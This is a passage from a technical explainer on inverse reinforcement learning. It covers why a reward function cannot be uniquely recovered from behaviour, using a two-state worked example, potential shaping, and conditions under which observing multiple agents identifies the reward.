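# Inferring a Reward Function from Behaviour: Identifiability and the Problem of Ground Truth

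## What does it mean to infer a reward, and what would count as the true one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Researchers usually express the agent's aim as a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action. The agent tries to accumulate this reward over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who want to know what workers value in a job, health economists who study how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who watch expert drivers to build a machine that drives like them. In each case the observer has a record of decisions but cannot directly observe the reward behind them.

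Many reward functions could have produced the same log of behaviour, and a longer log does not always help the observer choose among them. An agent that receives rewards can face a similar uncertainty when it has to work out what its designer meant those rewards to indicate.

### A world with two states

The usual setting for both questions is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it, so a reward of 1 three steps away is worth γ³ now.

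A simple world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. Staying always leaves the agent where it is, and switching always moves it to the other state. The agent earns 1 each time it stays in B and 0 for anything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, with π(a|s) the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onward. An agent that stays in B for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V(B) = 10 under the best policy. From A, the best action is to switch, which earns nothing and moves the agent to B, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

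The Q-function gives the worth of a single action, on the supposition that the agent chooses well ever after:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) is then the largest Q(s,a) available in s. Staying in A for one step before switching gives Q(A, stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, against 9 for switching at once. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets R depend on the next state as well. This makes no difference within one environment, because R can be averaged over the possible next states, but that average changes if the transition probabilities do.

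In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent does not have these numbers in advance. After each action it receives a number, the reward signal, and adjusts. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just taken part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the estimates converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the adjustments shrink slowly enough.

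### The inverse problem and its origins

IRL reverses the calculation. The observer sees the agent switch out of A and stay in B, and asks which R would lead an agent to act that way.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked control engineers to find all the performance measures for which a given rule for steering a system is best. Kalman answered the question in full for a narrow class, linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand as an early case in which the choices unfold over time. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices among alternatives to sequences of choices, and this work became a foundation of the field economists call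 dynamic discrete choice.

In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then described the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and called the size of this set "degeneracy". The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic for choosing among the rewards that fit, which is to pick one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This excludes the zero reward but does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the agent had.

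### Inference from behaviour and inference from a signal

The meaning of "true reward" depends on who is inferring it. For an observer studying an agent's behaviour, it is the function that produced the behaviour. This is a claim about the agent's motives, and it assumes that a reward function can represent the agent's preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that work on IRL typically makes this assumption, and they refer to natural kinds of preference that no reward function can express. An agent with such preferences has no true reward, but an IRL algorithm will still return a reward function.

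An agent may also have to reason about its own reward. Suppose that B contains a charger with a lamp above it. The designer of the two-state world wants the agent to charge there, and a sensor sends the agent a 1 whenever it stays under the lamp. The agent receives these numbers directly, but it does not know whether they are meant to reward charging or staying under the lamp. The true reward here is whatever the designer meant the signal to measure. It is a fact about the designer's preferences, and it may never have produced any behaviour.

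*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) formalises this problem. The agent has a proxy reward function, the decision problem the designer wrote it for, and a set of candidate rewards, and it must infer which candidate the designer intended. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer's preferences over outcomes are also too complex to codify exactly, but the agent simply optimises the proxy.

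Inferring a reward from behaviour has the same logical form as inferring it from a signal. In both cases, a hidden reward produces something observable, and the reasoner works backwards from the observations to the reward. If several rewards would produce the same observations, collecting more of them won't help the reasoner tell those rewards apart. For example, if a designer tests a robot only on ground without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour in every test.

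### From a reward to a choice

An observer inferring a reward from an agent's choices has to assume something about how the reward leads to those choices. This assumption is called the behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms assume optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice or maximum causal entropy.

Under optimal choice, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q, so seeing it leave B even once would rule out the reward that gives 1 for staying there.

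Boltzmann-rational choice allows for mistakes and makes the costly ones rare:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

The right-hand side is the softmax function, and λ is the temperature (some authors write β for 1/λ). As λ approaches 0, the agent almost always takes the best action, and as λ grows, it comes closer to choosing every action equally often. In the two-state world, an agent in A switches 71% of the time when λ is 1 and 52% when λ is 10.

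Maximum causal entropy keeps the softmax and changes what goes into it. At every step the agent gets, on top of its reward, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its own policy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. The best policy for this objective is a softmax of the soft Q-function:

Qsoft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Vsoft(s′)

Vsoft(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Qsoft(s,b)/λ)

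The two softmax models differ in how the agent looks ahead. A Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would choose perfectly from the next step on, even though its later choices will also be noisy. A maximum-causal-entropy agent takes that later randomness into account. In the two-state world, doing so reduces the advantage of being in B rather than A from 1 to about 0.76, which makes the agent slightly less decisive.

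| State and action | R | Q | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational, λ = 1 | Maximum causal entropy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0% | 29% | 33% |
| A, switch | 0 | 9.0 | 100% | 71% | 67% |
| B, stay | 1 | 10.0 | 100% | 87% | 84% |
| B, switch | 0 | 8.1 | 0% | 13% | 16% |

Skalse and Abate illustrate why someone might choose so as to maximise entropy with a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with several connections would be slightly faster. A traveller with limited foresight has reason to avoid plans that one missed connection would spoil, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this. Rawat and Rust, however, find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policies. Economists instead assume that the agent always picks the best action but knows things the observer does not. Each action has a private shock ε(a), a temporary reason for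 or against it, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

If these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the chance that an action is the best one is exactly the softmax formula. If they also average zero, the expected value of the best action is exactly the logarithm in Vsoft. Kang uses these two facts to prove that the entropy account and the private-shock account, once their scales match, give the same Q-function, the same policy and the same distribution of observed histories. So no record of states and actions can distinguish a person who likes variety from a person with private reasons. The accounts also differ on what the true reward is. If the shocks are real, the agent acts at a given moment on R plus the shock, and an observer could hope to recover only R.

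### Estimation error and non-identifiability

An observer can estimate the policy of the maximum-causal-entropy agent in the table by counting its actions. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy this way, taking π(a|s) to be roughly the share of visits to s on which the agent took a. After 100 visits to A, the observed share of switches will typically be within about five percentage points of the true 67%, and after 10,000 visits within about half a point. This estimation error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting too. Cao and colleagues therefore set estimation aside and ask what an observer who knew the policy and the transition probabilities exactly could infer about the reward.

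Even that observer could not identify the reward. Rawat and Rust demonstrate this by setting the reward of each action equal to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. In the two-state world, with λ = 1, this gives −1.09 for staying in A, −0.41 for leaving A, −0.17 for staying in B and −1.86 for leaving B. An agent with these rewards has a soft value of zero in both states and chooses with exactly the probabilities in the last column of the table, so a reward that only restates the behaviour fits it perfectly.

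A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, either exactly or up to changes treated as harmless, such as adding the same constant everywhere. Otherwise it is non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises reward inference for any source of data. Let R∗ be the true reward, and let f stand for everything that turns a reward into data, including the environment and the behavioural model. The observer receives x = f(R∗). As its data grow without bound, a reasonable method converges to some R with f(R) = x. This limiting reward need not equal R∗. If several rewards give the same x, the method's tie-breaking rule determines which one it reaches.

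*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates the expert's policy and then uses a least-squares rule to reconstruct one particular reward from it. This gives the estimate a definite target, even though other rewards fit equally well. Guarantees about such an estimate bound its distance from the target, but they do not establish whether the expert was pursuing that reward.

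The remaining ambiguity can be harmless. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in a certain environment. If every R with f(R) = f(R∗) also has g(R) = g(R∗), then computing g from any limiting reward gives the correct result.

### Imitation and prediction

Imitation in an unchanged environment is such a use. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng treated an expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features. One of their examples was driving, where the trade-offs are hard to write down. Their method can reproduce the expert's performance without finding the expert's weights, because it only has to match how much of each feature the expert accumulates. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110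 million Google Maps trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A function that ranked the routes identically would have done as well, even if it misdescribed travellers' motives.

Predicting what agents will do in a different environment may require knowing the specific reward they face, rather than just some reward that fits their past behaviour. Cao and colleagues make this point by applying the Lucas critique to IRL. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to forecasting models based on how people had behaved under existing government policy. People's decision rules depend partly on policy, so a new policy changes the rules the forecast relies on.

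Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied them much, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower rate. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the same people would act under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody had observed such a tax regime, so these predictions are only as reliable as the inferred preferences.

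The same difficulty can arise in the two-state world. Suppose one optimal agent is rewarded 1 each time it chooses "stay" in B, and another is rewarded 1 for every step it begins in B, whatever it does there. Both switch out of A and then stay in B forever. If someone then swaps the controls in B, "stay" sends the agent to A and "switch" keeps it in B. Once it has learned the new controls, the agent rewarded for being in B chooses "switch". The agent rewarded for choosing "stay" in B still does so, lands in A, returns to B and repeats the cycle, because a reward every second step is worth about 5.3 in all and "switch" earns it nothing. Someone who had copied the old policy would predict "stay" in B for both agents. Someone who had inferred a reward would do better only if they had picked the right one of the two, and the old behaviour gave no grounds for choosing between them.

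## Why can one agent's behaviour in one environment not settle its reward?

An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal learns very little from watching it. In the two-state world, the agent can stay or switch in A and stay or switch in B, so an optimal agent has only four possible policies, leaving ties aside. Its reward consists of four numbers, one for each state and action, and each can take any value. A wide range of rewards must therefore lead to the same policy. Cao and colleagues note that an optimal agent's choices do not vary smoothly with its reward. Most small changes in the reward have no effect, but crossing a threshold makes the agent choose a different action.

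Like a reward of zero everywhere, any constant reward makes every policy optimal, so nothing an optimal agent does could count against it.

### Ng and Russell's condition

The set of rewards that Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* comes from a simple condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides, derives for rewards that depend only on the state. The agent earns R(s) whichever action it takes in s, so R(s) drops out of any comparison between actions there, and only the states they lead to matter. The policy is optimal if, in every state s and for every other action a,

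Σ_s′ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the agent takes in s, and V is the value of following π. V depends linearly on the reward because V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. The condition is therefore a list of linear inequalities on R, one for each state and each action the agent does not take there.

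Suppose the agent switches out of A and stays in B. Then V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). In both states the agent ends up in B when it could have ended up in A, so both inequalities reduce to V(B) ≥ V(A), and therefore R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer learns only that B is no worse than A. The agent might value B at 1 and A at 0, or B at 1,000 and A at 0, or both at 3. Researchers select a single reward function from those that fit by adding a second objective, such as the wide margin that Ng and Russell proposed. According to *Lecture 23*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, the choice of objective varies with the application.

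Even more rewards fit the behaviour if they can also depend on the action. Cao and colleagues suggest that one could give any positive reward to each action the agent takes and zero to all the others, but this can fail. If switching out of A earned 100 and staying in B earned 1, an agent in B would do better to move back and forth between the states, collecting the 100 each time it left A. That is worth about 474 to it, against 10 for staying. Giving every observed action the same positive reward does work, because the agent then earns the highest available reward at every step.

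### What choice frequencies add

A softmax agent makes costly mistakes more rarely than cheap ones, so its choice frequencies reveal how far apart the actions are. Taking the ratio of two probabilities in the same state gives

λ log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

where Q is the soft Q-function if the agent maximises causal entropy. Kang calls this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after the economists who used it in 1993.

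If an agent with λ = 1 stays 80% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B, then staying must be better than switching by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in A, and the two actions must be equally good in B. If the agent were optimal, the observer could learn only which action was better in A, not by how much. The size of the gap depends on λ, which the observer has to know or assume. With λ = 2, the same frequencies would imply a gap of 2.77 in A.

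These gaps still don't determine the reward. Each one compares two actions in the same state, so the observer never learns how Q in A compares with Q in B. Each Q-value also adds the reward the agent gets now to the reward it expects later. The gap of 1.39 could mean that the agent enjoys the act of staying in A, or that it dislikes what would follow in B. Cao and colleagues see this mixture of immediate reward and preferences over future states as the fundamental obstacle.

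### Every reward that fits a noisy policy

For an agent that maximises causal entropy, Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains. Take any policy π that gives every action some positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 is that there is exactly one reward for which π is the agent's policy and v is its soft value function:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

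To check this, suppose that v is the agent's value function and compute the soft Q-function from R. The two terms containing γ cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for Vsoft gives v(s) + λ log Σ_b π(b|s). The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the soft value is v(s), as supposed. The probability of choosing a is then exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which is π(a|s).

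No value function other than v is consistent with the same R. Cao and colleagues show that if W were another, its largest excess over v at any state would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, that excess cannot be positive. The same argument shows that W cannot fall below v at any state, so W and v are the same function.

The formula also covers every reward that could have produced the policy. Any reward R has a soft value function V, and the agent's softmax choices satisfy λ log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s). Solving for R gives the formula with v = V. If the behavioural model is right, the true reward is in the family, but we can't tell from the policy which v gives it.

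Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy gives only k − 1 independent facts per state, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s). One is trivial, because adding a constant c to every v(s) adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. The other n − 1 change which actions the agent finds rewarding.

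A deadline does not by itself make the reward identifiable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a task that ends after T steps, where both the policy and the reward may change between steps. The value after the last step is zero, but v can still take any value in every state at each of the T steps.

### One policy, three rewards

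The table shows how different the members of a family can be. It lists rewards for the agent that stays 80% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B, using three choices of v, written as (v(A), v(B)), with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

| State and action | Frequency | R if v = (0, 0) | R if v = (0, 10) | R if v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 80% | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| A, switch | 20% | −1.61 | −10.61 | 8.39 |
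| B, stay | 50% | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| B, switch | 50% | −0.69 | 9.31 | −9.69 |

When v = (0, 0), the rewards are log π(a|s), which is just the observed behaviour on a log scale. The soft Q-values equal these rewards, so exponentiating them gives the observed frequencies of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5.

With v = (0, 10), the agent must add the discounted value of the next state to each reward. In A, staying is worth −0.22 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.22, and switching is worth −10.61 + 0.9 × 10 = −1.61. These are the same Q-values as before, so the agent again stays 80% of the time. In B, staying is worth 0.31 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.31, and switching is worth 9.31 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.31, so the agent does each half the time. The soft values also match v, since they are log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0 in A and 9.31 + log 2 = 10 in B.

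The explanations for these numbers differ so much that the observer cannot tell even which of the two actions in B has the higher reward. Under v = (0, 0), both actions in B are equally unrewarding. Under v = (0, 10), leaving B has a reward 9 higher than staying, but the agent still stays half the time because being in B is valuable. Under v = (10, 0), leaving B has a reward 9 lower than staying, but the agent still leaves half the time because being in A is valuable.

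Every IRL method has to choose some v, and the choice can be hard to spot. Many maximum-entropy methods assume that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this is like giving every state the same value, which treats the demonstrator as myopic. If a driver brakes early for a distant red light, such a method would infer that the driver likes braking.

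A more elaborate algorithm has the same limit. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. Kang shows that if the learner succeeds completely in an environment without randomness, the classifier's score for an action is log π(a|s). This is the reward for v = (0, 0), and an observer could have found it by counting actions. The method also tries to separate immediate reward from future value within that score, but the separation is unique only under further restrictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also concludes that adversarial methods generally do not resolve the ambiguity without further assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

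### Potential shaping

The rewards in the table differ from one another by potential shaping. To shape a reward, choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Changing v from (0, 0) to (0, 10) is equivalent to using the potential Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10, which is minus the change in v because the formulas have opposite signs. This change subtracts 9 from the reward for moving to B, adds 1 to the reward for staying there and adds 10 to the reward for leaving.

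The agent loses 9 in shaping reward when it enters B, but it always gets back the same amount, discounted to the time of entry. If it leaves at the next step, it gets 10, which is worth 9. If it stays for one step and then leaves, it gets 1 and then 10, worth 0.9 + 8.1 = 9. If it never leaves, it gets 1 at every step, which is also worth 9. The shaping terms cancel like this along any path, leaving only −Φ of the state where the path began. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently.

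Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. It also preserves softmax choices, because it shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between them. Kang traces the converse to the economists Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice. They proved that two rewards that give the same choice probabilities in the same environment can differ only by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues proved the equivalent result for entropy-maximising agents.

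### Redistributing reward over next states

A further ambiguity appears when the reward can depend on where the agent lands. Suppose the switch in A moves the agent to B only 80% of the time. The agent might receive 1 for every attempt, 1.25 for every successful attempt, or 5 for every failed attempt. All three rewards average 1 per attempt, so an agent that maximises its expected total acts the same way under each of them. Someone watching it press the switch could not tell whether it was rewarded for reaching B or for failing to reach it.

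Skalse and Abate call a change to the reward an S′-redistribution if it leaves the reward's average over next states the same for every state and action. This includes any change to the reward for transitions that never happen. In the original two-state world, staying in A never leads to B, so the reward for choosing to stay in A but landing in B could be a million without affecting behaviour. If the environment changed so that this transition could happen, that reward would matter a great deal.

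This ambiguity does not appear in Cao and colleagues' theorem, because their rewards depend only on the state and action.

### The exact ambiguity under noisy choice

Skalse and Abate determine exactly which rewards lead to the same policy for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents. For the last two, which act noisily, two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

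An observer would nevertheless infer different rewards under the two noisy models. A Boltzmann-rational agent expects to choose perfectly afterwards, so the value of each state equals the Q-value of its best action. If both states have value zero, an agent of this kind that behaved as in the table would have rewards of 0, −1.39, 0 and 0. No potential turns these into any of the rewards in the table. The two models leave the observer with equally large families of rewards, but for this behaviour the families do not overlap, so the observer can reach the right family only by assuming the right model.

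These results assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm can move through a continuous range of positions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended the result for entropy-maximising agents to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, in tasks of fixed length. They proved that two rewards produce the same distribution of behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, ignoring differences in situations the agent has no chance of encountering. In a continuous state space, the unknown v is a function at each time step, rather than the list of n numbers it would be in a finite environment.

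The same paper also shows how an estimate can improve quickly while the ambiguity remains. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure of error excludes changes in the weights that leave the behaviour the same, so the fast rate applies only to the part of the reward that behaviour can determine.

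### Why the ambiguity is harmless where the agent was observed

Someone who wants the reward only to find good policies for the same environment can ignore the ambiguity that the noisy models leave. Shaping changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, and redistribution leaves it unchanged, so every reward in the family ranks the policies in the same order.

The rewards for v = (0, 0) and v = (0, 10) illustrate this. Without the entropy bonus, an agent that starts in A and stays there collects a total of −2.2 under either reward. One that moves from A to B and stays there collects −7.8, and one that starts in A and shuttles between the two collects −11.8. If the agent starts in B, every total is 10 higher under v = (0, 10) than under v = (0, 0), so the order is the same. A machine built to maximise either reward would go to A and stay there.

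Skalse and Abate also define STARC metrics, a family of distances between rewards that measure how much an agent could lose by pursuing one reward when the other is the true one. Two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. Every reward that fits a noisy agent's policy is at distance zero from the true reward.

An observer who knows λ can recover the scale of the rewards from noisy behaviour, as well as the ranking, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but makes an agent with the same λ more decisive. Without knowing λ, the observer can recover the ranking but not the scale.

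All of this depends on the agent choosing as the model assumes, and on the transition probabilities and discount factor staying the same. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor changes, two reward functions in the family can lead to different policies. Behaviour from a suitably different second environment can therefore help the observer choose between them.

### Why an optimal agent leaves the ranking open

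For optimal agents, the set of rewards that fit is much larger. Skalse and Abate assume for their main result that the observer sees every action that is optimal in each state. Two rewards R and R′ then have the same optimal actions if and only if some function ψ of the state satisfies

Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R′(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R, and for no others. In other words, one can give each state any value at all, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they achieve exactly that value, and then make every other action worse by any amount.

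If each state has one best action, there are n values and n(k − 1) shortfalls to choose. These make nk free numbers, as many as there are rewards to find. To match the behaviour, the shortfalls only have to be positive. A noisy agent's choice frequencies would determine all the shortfalls, leaving only the n values free.

Any reward in this set has the same best policies as the true one, so it is good enough for someone who wants an optimal policy in the same environment. But it may rank the other policies differently. Suppose that staying in B earns 1 and leaving B incurs a penalty of 5. An optimal agent moves from A to B and stays there. It does the same if the penalty applies to staying in A instead. Now suppose that an engineer builds a machine to pursue the inferred reward, and that the machine starts in A and a fault prevents it from staying in B. It can remain in A or shuttle between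 the states. If the penalty is for leaving B, the machine loses nothing by remaining in A and about 24 in total by shuttling. If the penalty is for staying in A, it loses 50 by remaining there and nothing by shuttling. The expert's behaviour doesn't show the engineer which option is better, because the expert could always stay in B and never had to choose between them.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment, except one with a single state and two actions. A particular agent's behaviour can still determine how its reward ranks policies. If there is one state with three actions and the agent finds two of them optimal, a policy is worse the more often it takes the third. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good.

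Ties between optimal actions cause a further difficulty when an agent takes only some of them. A commuter with two equally good routes may take the same one every day out of habit, and an observer cannot tell whether the other route is just as good or worse. Skalse and Abate show that if optimal agents may leave out optimal actions, their behaviour no longer determines even the full set of optimal policies. The constant reward then fits the behaviour again, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might always happen to switch out of A and stay in B, just as an agent that wanted to be in B would.

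## Which further observations would determine the reward?

A noisy agent's choice frequencies determine the reward except for one free number per state, the value v(s). Observing behaviour under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities can sometimes fix these numbers, because the immediate rewards stay the same while the expected discounted future rewards change.

### Two agents with one reward

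Cao and colleagues consider two agents that maximise causal entropy with the same known λ. The agents share a reward function, but one may discount the future more heavily than the other or act in an environment with different transition probabilities. The formula for every reward that fits a noisy policy applies to each of them, with unknown values v for one agent and ṽ for the other. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

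λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′)

The observer knows both policies, so these are linear equations in v and ṽ. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and 2n unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

Suitable constants w and w̃ always satisfy this condition. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the condition implies that at least one of w and w̃ is constant. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for such a pair, either no reward fits both agents or the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

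If one agent in the two-state world has γ = 0.9 and another has γ̃ = 0.5, the equations for staying are 0.1w(s) = 0.5w̃(s), so w̃ = 0.2w in both states. The equation for switching out of A is then w(A) − 0.9w(B) = 0.2w(A) − 0.1w(B), which reduces to w(A) = w(B), so the pair is value-distinguishing.

As a numerical example of the recovery, suppose that both agents earn 1 for staying in B and 0 for anything else, with λ = 1. The observer does not know this and sees the following frequencies.

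| State and action | Patient agent, γ = 0.9 | Impatient agent, γ̃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| A, switch | 66.5% | 58.6% |
| B, stay | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| B, switch | 15.6% | 20.6% |

Let D be v(B) − v(A) for the patient agent and D̃ the same difference for the impatient one. In A, the log-odds of switching rather than staying are 0.686 for the patient agent and 0.348 for the impatient one. Both agents have the same immediate rewards, so the gap must come from future value, which gives 0.9D − 0.5D̃ = 0.337 (calculated from the unrounded log-odds). Comparing how often each agent stays in B with how often it stays in A gives a second equation, 0.1D − 0.5D̃ = −0.272. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D = 0.76. Putting this value into the formula gives a reward for staying in B that is 1 higher than the other three rewards, which are all equal. The only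 remaining unknown is a constant added to all four rewards.

The equations can also have no solution. In this world, the log-odds of staying in A and of staying in B must add up to the same total for both agents, because the future terms cancel. Here the total is 1 for each. If an observer instead found totals of 1 and 2, the agents would have different rewards or at least one would not be choosing as the model assumes.

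### A pair that fails, and a test for others

Observing a second agent with a different discount factor and different dynamics can still add no information about the reward. Suppose the first agent acts in the two-state world with γ = 0.81. The second has γ̃ = 0.9, but at every step there is a 10% chance that something overrides its action and puts it in A or B at random. The override adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The action takes effect the other 90% of the time, so the value of the state it leads to is weighted by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as it is for the first agent. Both agents therefore choose with identical frequencies whatever their shared reward is, and watching the second reveals no more than watching the first for longer. In terms of the definition, w = w̃ with w(A) = 1 and w(B) = −1 satisfies the condition without being constant.

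The definition alone is hard to check for a pair of large problems. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces the check to a calculation. For each action a, the calculation places the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix with 2n columns, where n is the number of states. The rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most 2n − 1, because adding a constant to the reward never changes either agent's behaviour. The two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches 2n − 1. With two states, the required rank is 3. The patient and impatient agents reach it, but the pair with the random override has rank 2.

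When only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. One subtracts the transition matrix of one action from each of the others, stacks the differences, and checks that the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. The result doesn't depend on which two discount factors are used, as long as they differ. In linear problems with quadratic costs, the class that Kalman studied, Cao and colleagues found that a second discount factor is always enough.

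Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair. The rank was also high enough for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often a move did not go as intended. Both policies can come from one person, such as an investor whose preferences stay fixed while the market changes, provided the investor adapts to the change.

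### Rewards that no environment reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable whose next value depends only on its present value, no number of agents can determine the reward up to a constant. Common examples of such variables are the weather, customer demand and stock market movements. A farmer may be happier on sunny days but can't bring them about, so this part of the reward doesn't influence any decision, even if the farmer moves somewhere with a different climate.

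The second example is a standard model of corporate investment, in which a firm chooses how much capital to add while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, there are 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. Two firms facing different volatility gave a rank of only 552.

In a game, other players' choices can play the same role as the weather. Suppose two drivers simultaneously choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the first resents the second using the bridge, whichever route the first takes. When the second driver takes the bridge, this resentment lowers the first driver's reward by the same amount on either route, so the first driver's best reply to each choice is unchanged. Observing play in this game could therefore reveal at most a reward that preserves strategic behaviour, meaning each player's comparison of their own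 options given what the others do, and not how much a player cares about another's choice in itself.

### Experiments the observer designs

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments, whereas so far the observer has used whatever second environment was available. The agents are optimal rather than noisy, and the reward depends only on the state.

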